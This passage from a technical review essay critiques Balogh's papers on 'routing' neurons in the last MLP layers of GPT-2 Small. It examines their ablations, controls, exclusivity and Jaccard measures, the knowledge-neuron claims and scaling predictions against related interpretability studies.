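Exclusivity doesn't rise with depth either, after accounting for firing rates. The score expected by chance depends mostly on how often the exception neuron fires, and hardly at all on its busier partner. If the two neurons fired independently, and the partner fired on 50 to 95% of tokens, the score would be about 91% in layer 0, 92% in layer 7, 73 to 79% in layer 8 and 80 to 83% in layer 10. The actual scores are well above chance in layer 7, at 99%, and in layer 8, but only a few points above it in layers 0 and 10. By this measure, the clearest single pair is at the start of the decision phase, four layers below the top.

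Only the mean residual column rises steadily, and it shows no sign of three phases. It grows by 19 to 28% with every layer from 6 to 11, including the step from layer 6 to layer 7, where the decision phase begins. Much of this growth may come from MLP outputs getting larger. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the residual stream gets longer with depth in many models, by about 4.5% per layer through most of GPT-2 XL and faster than exponentially in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs of attention and the MLPs grow along with it. If an MLP's output doubles in length and the surrogate captures the same share of it, the nonlinear residual doubles too. This explanation fits Whipp's finding that the surrogate misses a smaller share of the variance in layer 11 than in layer 8.

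The same post reports that in GPT-2 XL, the share of neurons with a positive input to GELU rises from about layer 5 to layer 20. If something similar happens in GPT-2 Small, more neurons in later layers would be active enough to qualify for the consensus, and the consensus groups would be larger without any new form of coordination. Balogh could test this by reporting how many neurons in each layer pass the 75% criterion.

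The table is best read as a late cluster of routing neurons with an outlier at layer 0. Even the cluster depends on the method, since Balogh's later survey found nothing comparable below layer 11.

### Random neurons and random weights

Balogh checked the layer 11 result against random sets of neurons and against an untrained network. In 220 of the 1,000 random sets, the quiet neuron was more exclusive than neuron 2123, so 2123's exclusivity isn't unusual. The firing rates probably explain why. A neuron that fires on 2% of tokens, independently of everything else, scores about 98% on exclusivity.

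None of the 1,000 sets matched the consensus gradient. That is much better evidence, but the comparison isn't quite even, because Balogh searched 3,072 neurons for the real set and drew the others at random. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for scientific authors and reviewers, describes a similar problem called circular analysis, which means selecting part of the data for some feature and then testing for a related feature on the same data. With half a million tokens, the gradient can't be a sampling fluke, but it's unclear how rare such sets are. There are far more than 1,000 ways to choose eight neurons, and a deliberate search might find others with gradients as steep.

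In the untrained network, neuron 2123 showed no gradient. For the follow-up, Balogh ran another untrained network, in which the exception neuron fired on about 64% of tokens. Its firing rate varied by less than 2 percentage points with the consensus level, compared with 94 points in the trained model.

Two papers show why this kind of control is needed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a larger set of features meant to be easier to interpret. In many settings, features from Pythia models with random weights scored about as well on interpretability as features from trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and standard statistics reported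 brain activity related to human emotions. The paper recommends repeating an analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and calls ruling out such false findings "a low bar".

Balogh's test of neuron 2123 is less demanding than that. In an untrained network, neuron 2123 is an arbitrary neuron that we wouldn't expect to respond to those seven partners, so we would expect a flat rate. Running the same analysis would mean repeating the whole search on the untrained model, in all twelve layers, and reporting the steepest gradient it finds. Both of Balogh's checks cover only neurons in layer 11. The three phases have no control of this kind, and it would be useful to know whether the search also finds gateways in an untrained network.

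The gradient also weakens at some thresholds. Balogh repeated the measurement with six thresholds from 0.01 to 1.0 and reports that the difference between consensus levels was always at least 11 percentage points. So the direction is consistent, but the 94-point range is specific to one way of counting.

Independent evidence also suggests that neuron 2123 is unusual, but points to a different role. Two years earlier, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) had listed it among six "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. These neurons have unusually long output columns that point almost entirely in directions W_U maps to nearly zero. When such a neuron fires, it makes the residual stream longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink. The model becomes less confident, but its top guess rarely changes. To test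 this, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation, once letting the LayerNorm divisor change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the divisor made little difference for 100 random neurons but removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect.

Three more of the six entropy neurons (584, 2378 and 2910) are among the 20 that Balogh later assigned to the exception handler, which also includes neuron 2123. This overlap makes it unlikely that Balogh's search picked out meaningless neurons. But sorting tokens by residual length favours neurons like these, because a linear surrogate can't reproduce a neuron that switches on and off, and the residual this leaves grows with the length of the neuron's output column. For some of the tokens that appear to need heavy processing, the model may mainly be lowering its confidence.

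### How well the neurons predict the need for nonlinear processing

If these neurons route tokens, their activity should predict which tokens have long residuals. Balogh trained a logistic regression on the eight binarized neurons of layer 11 to identify the quarter of tokens with the longest residuals, and it classified 79.2% of tokens correctly. Always guessing "not in the top quarter" would be correct for 75% of tokens, so the regression makes about a sixth fewer errors than that baseline.

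A small decision tree did slightly better. It asks three yes/no questions about which neurons fire and then assigns the token to "linear OK" or "needs MLP". Its accuracy on held-out tokens was 80.7%, against 74.7% for always choosing the commoner label, so it removes about a quarter of the errors. A deeper tree, with five questions per token, tried to place each token in one of five residual classes and reached 34.7%, against a baseline of 25.2%. (Balogh calls these classes quintiles, but five equal groups would have a baseline of 20%.)

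These gains are real but modest. Balogh takes them as confirmation that a few binary conditions capture the routing decision well, but if those conditions decided which tokens get heavy processing, predictions based on them should have far fewer errors. Balogh doesn't compare the eight neurons with eight random ones or with a classifier that reads the MLP's input directly. Either comparison would help show whether the eight neurons are special.

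It is even harder to predict which tokens will be harmed by replacing the MLP with its linear surrogate, at least in GPT-2 Medium, where the gates do barely better than guessing. Balogh also looked in that model for regions of the residual stream where the MLP is consistently necessary or consistently unnecessary, grouping 15,000 tokens into 20 clusters at each of layers 1, 12 and 23. In every cluster, the effect of the replacement varied far more from token to token than its average differed from zero, and none of the 60 clusters clearly fell into either category.

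Balogh's other argument for a binary switch is that the exact activations do no better than 0s and 1s. The logistic regression on the same eight neurons reached 78.8% with continuous activations and 79.2% with binary ones. But the binary values are computed from the continuous ones and can't contain more information, so their small advantage must come from the classifier or from chance. A logistic regression can't set a threshold on an input by itself, and binarizing the activations provides one. A classifier that can choose its own thresholds might score higher than either figure using the continuous activations.

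How strongly the neurons fire matters for how much the MLP adds to the residual stream. When Balogh used the eight neurons to predict the length of the MLP's output vector, their continuous activations explained 36% of the variance and their binary ones explained 22%.

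## What the routing neurons in the last layer do

The MLP in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small adds a longer vector to the residual stream when fewer of the seven consensus neurons fire. Balogh sorted half a million tokens by how many of the seven had an activation above 0.1, and compared the layer's behaviour across these counts. Balogh then zeroed the whole MLP and measured how much worse the model performed.

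### The consensus gradient

| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires | Length of MLP output | Perplexity change without the MLP | Correct token's probability, with MLP ÷ without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | +43.3% | 1.15 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 | +32.6% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 | +31.6% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 | +26.7% | 1.03 |
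| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | +19.1% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 | +17.6% | 0.94 |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 | +14.7% | 0.90 |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | +10.1% | 0.85 |

The last four columns fall at every step. Balogh interprets this as a fast path and a slow path. When all seven neurons fire, the contributions of the 3,072 neurons mostly cancel out and the MLP has little effect. When this consensus breaks down, the contributions stop cancelling and the MLP applies its full nonlinear transformation to the token.

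Averages can't show whether there are two paths. Suppose tokens came in only two kinds, with an output length of about 201 where neuron 2123 fires and 69 where it doesn't. The averages at the six levels in between would be within 16% of the measured ones. A smooth change in length would also fit the measured averages. Balogh could settle this by publishing the spread of lengths at each level.

The damage from zeroing the MLP partly reflects the length of its output, since removing a longer vector changes the residual stream more. The damage per token is also a misleading guide to where the MLP is useful, because some groups contain many more tokens than others. Layer 11 is the last layer, so zeroing its MLP at one position affects only the prediction made there, and the loss increases can be added across tokens. The loss rises by 0.36 per token where no consensus neuron fires and by 0.096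 where all seven do, but the second group has eleven times as many tokens. It therefore accounts for about 16% of the MLP's total benefit, compared with 5% for the first group. About 61% of the benefit comes from tokens where at least five of the seven fire.

It is also unclear which tokens have no consensus neurons firing. In the March survey, Balogh describes them as function words such as "a" and "the", followed by a predictable next token. *Darkness Visible* describes 27% of them as paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, and says all seven consensus neurons fire on function words. In that paper, the model's top guess before the MLP has an average probability of only 0.057 when none of the seven fires. The perplexity at that point must then be at least 17.5 (1/0.057), but the March survey's figure without the MLP is 7.7.

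The likely cause is that *Darkness Visible* counts absolute activations, which leaves only 0.1% of tokens with no consensus neurons firing, compared with 2.3% in the March paper. A level such as "seven of seven" therefore refers to different tokens in the two papers.

### Reporting a route and controlling it

Neuron 2123 is a good indicator of how nonlinear the MLP's output is. Balogh found that it fires on 80.7% of the tokens with the longest 5% of nonlinear residuals and on 0.4% of the tokens with the shortest 25%. But a neuron can indicate which kind of processing a token gets without helping to choose it. To test whether the neuron is a gate, a researcher can change only that neuron and see whether the token's processing changes.

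When Balogh zeroed neuron 2123, perplexity changed by less than 0.1% at every consensus level. Forcing the neuron on at full consensus had no measurable effect. Balogh concludes that the neuron is "diagnostic, not causal", and compares it to a vote-counting display that can be removed without changing the election.

Neuron 2123 can't switch the layer's other neurons on or off, because all 3,072 neurons receive the same input vector and none receives another's activation. No later layer can use its output either, so it can only add its own column of W_out to the residual stream. The same is true of the consensus neurons, so they don't literally vote. The input vector and each neuron's learned weights determine how the tokens are sorted, and the number of consensus neurons firing is a convenient summary of the result. In an MoE model, by contrast, changing the router's scores changes which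 experts run.

The tiny effect of zeroing neuron 2123 doesn't set it apart either. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examined the layer 10 MLP of the same model on a task about completing a span of years. For most of the MLP's 3,072 neurons, knocking out a single neuron also had almost no effect.

The grammatical patterns raise the same issue. Balogh writes them as pseudocode, for example:

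IF neuron 2821 fires AND the other seven selected neurons are silent, THEN apply the function-word correction.

Balogh measured the condition, the pattern with an enrichment of 41.1. The "correction" is an interpretation, because Balogh did not force the pattern on or off to see whether this changes the treatment of function words.

The labels, which nobody has validated, also change between the two papers. In March, Balogh labelled neuron 2460 "content words" and neuron 2 "general punctuation". *Darkness Visible* labels neuron 2460 "relational embedding" and says it fires on words such as "an", "into" and "per". It labels neuron 2 "clausal continuation" and says it fires on "and" and "but" mid-clause. Some of these differences may arise because the definition of firing changed.

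### The 27-neuron program

Balogh's *Darkness Visible* extends the description of layer 11 from eight neurons to 27. Here the "exception path" means the 11.3% of tokens on which neuron 2123's activation exceeds 1.0. Balogh sorted 20 neurons into three groups by how often they fire on those tokens, and kept the seven consensus neurons as a fourth group.

| Group | Neurons | Firing rate on the exception path | Proposed function | Share of output length there | Perplexity change when zeroed |
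|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5, including 2123 | 90–100% | Push the prediction towards function words | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 35–88% | Suppress wrong candidates, repair split words | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 14–37% | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |
| Consensus | 7 | – | Fire on ordinary language | – | Not reported |

Balogh calls this a "fully legible routing program" and describes the roughly 3,040 remaining neurons as an opaque database. The ablations suggest that most of the MLP's effect on perplexity comes from the opaque part. Zeroing all 20 exception neurons together raises perplexity by 2.1%, while zeroing the whole MLP raised it by 16.9% in the March survey. About an eighth of the effect is still a lot for 20 neurons out of 3,072. Balogh doesn't report the effect of zeroing 20 other neurons with equally large outputs, which would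 be a useful comparison.

The MLP output is a sum with one term per neuron, so any division of the neurons into groups would add up to it equally well. So although Balogh also points out that the groups and the remaining neurons add up to the original output almost exactly, this is not evidence for the grouping.

The Core neurons produce more than half of the output on the exception path, but removing them barely changes average perplexity. Balogh attributes this to opposite effects that partly cancel in the average. Zeroing the neurons raises perplexity by 2.4% at low consensus and lowers it by 0.4% at high consensus, where most tokens are. Another likely reason is that two of the five Core neurons, 2123 and 2910, are among the entropy neurons identified by Stolfo and colleagues, which have large output weights but barely affect the logits directly.

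That also casts doubt on the "function words" label for these two neurons. To find out what a neuron promotes, researchers multiply its output column by W_U and list the tokens with the highest scores. This method always produces a list of top tokens, even when all the scores are close to zero.

Other results in the paper weaken the case for two separate routes. Neuron 2123's output column points in much the same direction as the average of the consensus neurons' columns (cosine 0.838), and Balogh notes that both push towards the same safe vocabulary. The mutual exclusion also depends on the threshold. If neuron 2123 counts as firing when its absolute activation exceeds 0.1, five of the seven consensus neurons fire about as often with it as they do overall.

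Balogh illustrates the program with the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". Before the MLP, the model's top prediction is "moon". Adding the Core's output shifts the prediction towards "the", the Differentiators suppress wrong candidates, and the remaining neurons bring "moon" back. Ten of twelve prompts followed this pattern. But the model adds all the contributions at once, so these intermediate predictions never occur in it. They depend on the order in which Balogh added the groups, and a different order could suggest different roles for the groups.

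### When the mean probability falls and the loss improves

*Darkness Visible* appears to contradict the ablations. When all seven consensus neurons fire, the MLP lowers the probability of the correct next token by 0.020 on average, and Balogh concludes that it is counterproductive in that case. The effect changes sign between four and five active consensus neurons. Similarly, in the last column of the March survey's table, the ratio is below 1 with four or more neurons. Yet removing the MLP raises perplexity at every consensus level, by 10.1% at full consensus.

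Both can be true of the same tokens. Here is an invented example with two tokens:

| | Probability without the MLP | Probability with the MLP | Loss without | Loss with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.693 | 0.799 |
| Token B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.507 | 3.219 |
| Mean | 0.265 | 0.245 | 2.100 | 2.009 |

In a two-token example, the MLP lowers the probability of a well-predicted token from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises that of a badly predicted token from 0.03 to 0.04. The mean probability falls by 0.020. But the loss is logarithmic, so it depends on ratios. The first token's loss rises by 0.105, while the second's falls by 0.288. Removing the MLP would therefore raise perplexity by 9.5%, from 7.45 to 8.17. These figures are close to Balogh's, but the example only shows that an MLP can lower both mean probability and perplexity.

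The mean probability assigned to the correct token is a poor guide to the quality of a prediction. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Unlike the log loss, mean probability is not proper. Suppose the next token has a 60% chance of being "the" and a 40% chance of being "a". Forecasting those probabilities gives an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while putting everything on "the" gives 0.60. A layer that corrects overconfidence will therefore look harmful by this measure.

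By this measure, even the MLP as a whole would appear harmful. Averaged over all consensus levels, Balogh's figures show a fall in mean probability of about 0.010, although the MLP clearly lowers perplexity. The MLP also improves accuracy at full consensus, where it moved the correct token into first place in 7,674 cases and out of first place in 3,530, a net gain of about 5 percentage points.

There is independent evidence that this MLP tempers confident predictions. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) gave GPT-2 Small 225 prompts asking for the capital of a country. They approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of its input vectors plus a constant vector. In layer 11, the constant points in almost the same direction as the average of all token vectors, weighted by word frequency (a cosine of 0.933), so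 adding it makes common words more likely. Subtracting it raised the probability of the correct capital from 15.5% to 25.9%.

Lv and colleagues suggest that the model hedges because training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. They call their explanation of the MLP's role anecdotal, since they could test it only in the GPT-2 family. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) later found something similar over several layers of other models, comparing the models' confidence with their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In Microsoft's phi-2, accuracy levels off around layer 26, while the mismatch between confidence and accuracy grows until about layer 28 and then shrinks towards the last layer.

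All this weakens Balogh's proposal to skip the MLP at full consensus, which is meant to both save computation and improve predictions. Balogh leaves the effect on overall perplexity to future work, but the March ablations allow an estimate. Adding 0.096 to the loss on 25.9% of tokens raises the average loss by 0.025, so perplexity would go up by about 2.5%. Skipping the MLP would save only about 1% of the multiplications GPT-2 Small performs with its weights, because one MLP accounts for about 4% of them and would be skipped for about a quarter of tokens.

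*Darkness Visible* puts 38% of tokens at full consensus, so the exact effect of skipping the MLP would differ under its definition. Using the linear surrogate for these tokens might be better than skipping the MLP, because the surrogate includes a constant offset that could keep much of the hedging. Balogh hasn't tested the surrogate on this group.

### Whether knowledge neurons store facts

Balogh also uses layer 11 to challenge a well-known claim about where language models keep facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few MLP neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is", they gave each neuron a score:

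score = a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt = P(a) − P(0)

Here a is the neuron's actual activation, and P(z) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to z and the others stay as they are. P′ is the slope of P. The score is therefore how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if this one neuron were set to zero.

Dai and colleagues then kept only neurons that scored highly across several phrasings of the same fact, to filter out those that respond to wording or grammar. This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts involving different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 0.09 neurons on average. Zeroing a fact's neurons cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

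Balogh applied the scoring method to layer 11 of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the 27-neuron program, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the program's neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer in 17 of the 20 prompts, and by 8.0 percentage points on average across all 20. Balogh concludes that these neurons perform routing and don't store facts.

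The best part of this evidence is that the same neurons recur. A neuron that stored the capital of France shouldn't also rank near the top for a question about Jupiter. The comparison with chance is less informative because, as Balogh acknowledges, the routing neurons have a large influence on the output and would tend to rank highly in any such test.

The knockout result is harder to interpret because, by the formula above, zeroing any single neuron with a positive score must lower the probability of the correct answer, yet zeroing the top 20 raises it. The neurons may interact when zeroed together. Or Balogh may have ranked them by the absolute size of their scores, which would include neurons that lower the probability of the correct answer. Dai and colleagues wouldn't call those knowledge neurons. Balogh doesn't say which ranking was used or mention filtering across phrasings. That filter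 might not have changed much, though, since neurons that recur across unrelated facts would probably also recur across phrasings of one fact.

Neither result shows that the neurons route anything, because neurons that make common words more likely whatever the prompt would produce both results. Such neurons would also recur across facts, and removing them would also help the correct answer. Lv and colleagues found something close to this in the same MLP, where subtracting the constant vector raised the correct capital's probability by about 10 points.

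Balogh's results also cover only one layer, and facts could be stored in earlier layers. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, the capital first became more likely than the country in layer 10, through the MLP, although an attention head in layer 9 could already turn some countries into their capitals. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found that in GPT-2, the first MLP layer strengthens the fact at the position of its subject, and attention later moves the information to the last position. Balogh's claim that knowledge reaches layer 11 through attention is therefore compatible with earlier MLPs having supplied it.

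For the same reason, the results provide little evidence about ROME, a method for changing a model's facts by editing the weights of an MLP. Balogh argues that these edits change routing, not stored facts. But ROME is based on the idea that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts, and Balogh's experiments didn't test those layers.

In a further test on 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of the neurons outside the program, without the rest of the residual stream, and checked which tokens they favoured. The correct answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. "Second" ranked first after "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for a prompt about France. This kind of test can miss a real contribution. When Lv and colleagues decoded the output of the layer 10 MLP by itself, both the country and the capital had a probability of about zero, even though adding that output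 to the residual stream put the capital ahead.

Others have criticised the knowledge-neuron idea without concluding that the neurons route. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same scoring method to find BERT neurons for grammar, including one shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Editing such neurons shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer the model ranked first. They argue that MLP weights still store "token expression patterns", associations between words that fall short of knowledge. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), published three months after *Darkness Visible*, still describes the evidence that MLPs store facts as strong.

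To test the storage claim in GPT-2 Small, Balogh would need to score neurons in all twelve layers, at the position of the fact's subject as well as at the end of the prompt, and knock out only those with positive scores.

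## Whether the structure grows gradually, appears only at the end, or fades in larger models

In the March survey of GPT-2 Small, Balogh found most of the consensus and exception neurons in layers 7 to 11. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh searched the same twelve layers and concluded that only layer 11 has readable routing, a pattern called terminal crystallization. The two conclusions are based on different measurements and contradict each other less than they seem to.

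### One measure used in opposite ways

*Darkness Visible* compares neurons by their Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = (tokens where both fire) / (tokens where at least one fires)

The Jaccard similarity of two neurons is 1 if they fire on exactly the same tokens and 0 if they never fire together. The exclusivity score in the March survey is 1 minus this similarity. For example, neurons 2123 and 2 have an exclusivity of 95.7%, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.043.

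In March, Balogh looked for neurons that tend not to fire together, and in the follow-up for neurons that do. Layers 7 to 10 could pass the first test and fail the second, because a layer can have an exception neuron that tends not to fire with a few consensus neurons without having any group of neurons that fire together.

The follow-up's figures have a more serious problem:

| Layers | Exception neuron's firing rate | Highest Jaccard similarity |
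|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 6–15% | 0.06–0.16 |
| 4–6 | 12–15% | 0.13–0.18 |
| 7–9 | 25–36% | 0.26–0.36 |
| 10 | 38.5% | 0.384 |
| 11, automatic search | 10.9% | 0.123 |
| 11, neurons already known | 11.3% | 0.998 |

The case for terminal crystallization is based on comparing two scores that were obtained differently. The 0.998 in the last row comes from neurons that Balogh had already identified in layer 11, while the 0.384 in layer 10, like the scores for the other layers, comes from an automatic search. When Balogh ran that search on layer 11, it missed the known structure and scored only 0.123, less than in any layer from 4 to 10. The search results therefore can't show that the other layers have no such structure.

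The scores in the other layers may be weak evidence of coordinated firing. Suppose an exception neuron fires on 38.5% of tokens and its partner fires on every token. They fire together on 38.5% of tokens and at least one fires on every token, so their similarity is 0.385 even without coordination. The measured score in layer 10 is 0.384. The highest similarity is also close to the exception neuron's firing rate in the other rows from the automatic search.

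Something similar could explain the score of 0.998. Balogh points out that two independent neurons that each fire 95% of the time would score about 0.90. That suggests the score covers only the exception path, where the five Core neurons fire on 90 to 100% of tokens. Neuron 2123 fires on all of those tokens by definition, so its similarity to any other neuron on them equals that neuron's firing rate. A neuron that fires on 99.8% of them would score 0.998.

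Balogh's controls don't remove this doubt. The highest similarity in an untrained network was 0.53, which is higher than in any trained layer before the last. Balogh also reports that the Core neurons' similarity stays at or above 0.45 at six firing thresholds, but 0.45 is below Balogh's cutoff of 0.5 for a high score.

The follow-up gives little reason to think that layer 11 is fundamentally different from the layers just below it. The March survey's late cluster of routing neurons is uneven and has no controls outside layer 11, but *Darkness Visible* does not refute it.

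### Conflicting counts of the same neurons

Neuron 2123 in layer 11 also has different firing rates in the two papers, 11.3% in March and 70.9% in the follow-up. The switch to absolute values can't explain this difference. GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, so the switch can only add tokens where the neuron's input is between roughly −1.5 and −0.25. About 60% of all tokens would have to fall in that range, but Balogh describes most of the neuron's activations as clustering near 0.3, which is too far from zero to come from negative inputs.

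The two definitions are equivalent at a threshold of 1.0, because no negative output reaches that magnitude, yet the rates differ (6.2% and 11.3%). Both papers report 11.3% but give different thresholds for it, so Balogh may have misstated one of the thresholds.

The consensus neurons show the same conflict, but to a lesser degree. They fire on an average of 74.5% of tokens in the March survey and 85.1% in the follow-up, as expected if the follow-up also counts small negative outputs as firing. Tokens on which none of the seven fire are therefore rarer in the follow-up, at 206 of 204,800.

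The seven neurons still tend to fall silent together under the changed definition, though the two papers disagree about when. If the neurons fired independently at the follow-up's rates, all seven would be silent on fewer than one of the 204,800 tokens on average. Balogh counted 206 such tokens, which is a small share of the total but hundreds of times more than independent firing would produce.

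### The tests on GPT-2 Medium and Large

Balogh's March tests on GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large reused the index numbers of the eight neurons in GPT-2 Small. The order of an MLP's neurons is arbitrary, so the same numbers don't identify matching neurons in another model. The results confirm that these are the wrong neurons. A consensus neuron should fire on more than 75% of tokens, but the seven tested as consensus neurons average about 7% in both larger models. In layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium, neuron 2123 fires on 1.7% of tokens when none of the seven fires and on 2.2% when three do. In layer 35 of GPT-2 Large, its rate rises from 1.6% to 10.1% over the same range. Balogh calls this a mild gradient, far weaker than the one in GPT-2 Small, but it is also in the opposite direction, since neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small fires less often as more consensus neurons fire.

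The choice of layer is also a problem. Layer 11 is only halfway through GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, so even a proper search there would not show what happens in the last layer. The published counts for GPT-2 Large do cover the last layer, but the main text discusses layer 11, where Balogh reports correlations above 0.98 among the top neurons. If those neurons fire together across ordinary text, the correlations would be evidence against terminal crystallization, because layer 11 is only a third of the way through that model. However, a few tokens with very large activations could also produce correlations that high.

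These tests therefore don't show whether the structure exists in larger models. Balogh acknowledges that each model's own exception neuron still needs to be found.

### Two predictions about larger models

Balogh treats the results from the larger models as consistent with the capacity hypothesis, the March survey's name for the idea that MLPs switch sharply only when they are narrow. Each MLP has 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small, 4,096 in GPT-2 Medium and 5,120 in GPT-2 Large. If the hypothesis is right, routing neurons are a compression trick found in small models and a poor guide to large ones. The index-number tests can't detect routing neurons, so they don't support this hypothesis either.

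*Darkness Visible* makes the rival prediction that the structure appears in the final layer of any model, which is layer 23 in GPT-2 Medium and layer 35 in GPT-2 Large. Balogh lists this as untested. Both ideas could be partly right if every model has switches in its last layer but they become less sharp as the MLPs get wider.

Width alone can't explain the pattern within GPT-2 Small. All twelve MLPs have 3,072 neurons, but Balogh found seven consensus neurons in layer 11 and none in layers 4 to 6. Whipp's measurements don't fit very well with a version of the capacity hypothesis in which later layers have more to compute with the same number of neurons, since the linear surrogate misses a much larger share of the output variance in layer 8 than in layer 11.

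Balogh suggests testing the hypothesis on narrower versions of GPT-2 and on larger models after pruning. It would be easier to test Pythia-160M, which has the same width and depth as GPT-2 Small. If width forces an MLP to switch sharply, Pythia-160M should have similar neurons.

Findings from the GPT-2 family alone may not generalize, because size has different effects in different families. When Balogh replaced the first MLP with its linear surrogate, perplexity rose by 16.9% in Pythia-160M, 9.5% in Pythia-410M, 27.1% in Pythia-1B and 513% in Pythia-2.8B, but by less than 2% in GPT-2 Large.

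Image classifiers provide some indirect evidence against the capacity hypothesis. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well images can be classified from only the sign of each neuron's output. They labelled each test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar signs in the last hidden layer. As networks became wider and deeper, this method's excess error over the full network shrank to under 3 percentage points.

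Their explanation is that in a layer of d neurons, the signs' contributions to the correct answer add up roughly in proportion to d, while random variation in activation strength partly cancels and grows only like √d. Width alone isn't enough, though. With a single hidden layer, the signs didn't favour the right class strongly enough even with 4,096 neurons.

Göring and colleagues also changed the signs and strengths separately. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to chance. Replacing every strength with a random number left residual networks, which add each layer's output to a running vector as transformers do, at 93 to 95% accuracy. The comparison is uneven because they let the damage from flipped signs spread through the layers in the first test but restored the original signs at every layer in the second. Even with the signs restored, plain feedforward networks with GELU lost about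 34 points of accuracy.

The on/off patterns became more informative in wider networks, the opposite of what we would expect if wider networks processed inputs more smoothly. But these patterns include every neuron in the layer, so they could carry all the information even if no small group of neurons could be read by a person as a switch. The networks were also small, and Göring and colleagues leave language models to future work.

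Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on whether readable neurons become rarer in larger language models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, they ran the same text through models from different families and matched the neurons whose activations were most strongly correlated, which they call Rosetta neurons. The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Over the range they studied, from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, the total grows 50-fold and the number of Rosetta neurons grows 7- to 15-fold, so their share of the total falls to between a seventh and a third of what it was.

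The Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models, meaning that each one's output favoured a small set of tokens more strongly, while the other neurons stayed unselective. Dravid and colleagues didn't test whether any of them route tokens. If routing neurons follow the same trend, larger models should contain more and clearer routing neurons, but scattered among many more neurons that are hard to interpret, so checking eight index numbers would almost certainly miss them.

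### Evidence from other models

No one appears to have published an independent replication of either survey by December 2026, although Balogh has released code and data for *Darkness Visible*. No one seems to have published a search for consensus neurons in a model with gated activations such as SwiGLU, either. The available evidence comes from studies of other questions.

Several papers suggest that the last layer is unusual in other models too. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) compared the direction each neuron responds to with the direction it adds to the residual stream. In their 405-million-parameter models, 83% of neurons push against the direction that activates them, as do nearly all of the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer. Strongly coupled neurons that reinforce their own input appeared only at the two ends of the stack, and in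 the released model OLMo-1B only in the last layer. This fits the idea that the final layer is special, but it also recalls the exception neuron that Balogh found in layer 0 in the March survey.

Gated models also show a depth trend. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) makes a similar comparison in 12 models. It finds that neurons that reinforce their input dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards neurons that weaken it. Neither study examined which neurons fire together, so neither shows whether these neurons sort tokens.

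In GPT-2 Small, the last MLP often lowers the probability of a token that the model already favours, and this may also happen in newer models. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B when they choose between two software tools. The last MLP narrowed the winning tool's lead in 27 of 32 runs on Gemma and 30 of 32 on Qwen. The effect came from the direction of the MLP's output, not from the final normalization, so its mechanism differs from that of the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. It also doesn't require a switch, since an MLP could make such a correction smoothly.

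Other results suggest that GPT-2 is unusual. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed a concept's direction from the residual stream, which was expected to make the concept harder to detect. In GPT-2 Small, where the direction was removed at the last layer, the concept became easier to detect in 12 of 17 cases. The same happened in 10 of 17 cases in GPT-2 Medium, but never in any other model tested, including Pythia-160M and OPT-125M, which have 12 layers like GPT-2 Small. The cause is unknown, but the results show that two models of the same depth can behave quite differently near the last layer, so a structure found only in GPT-2 Small may not be typical even of small models.

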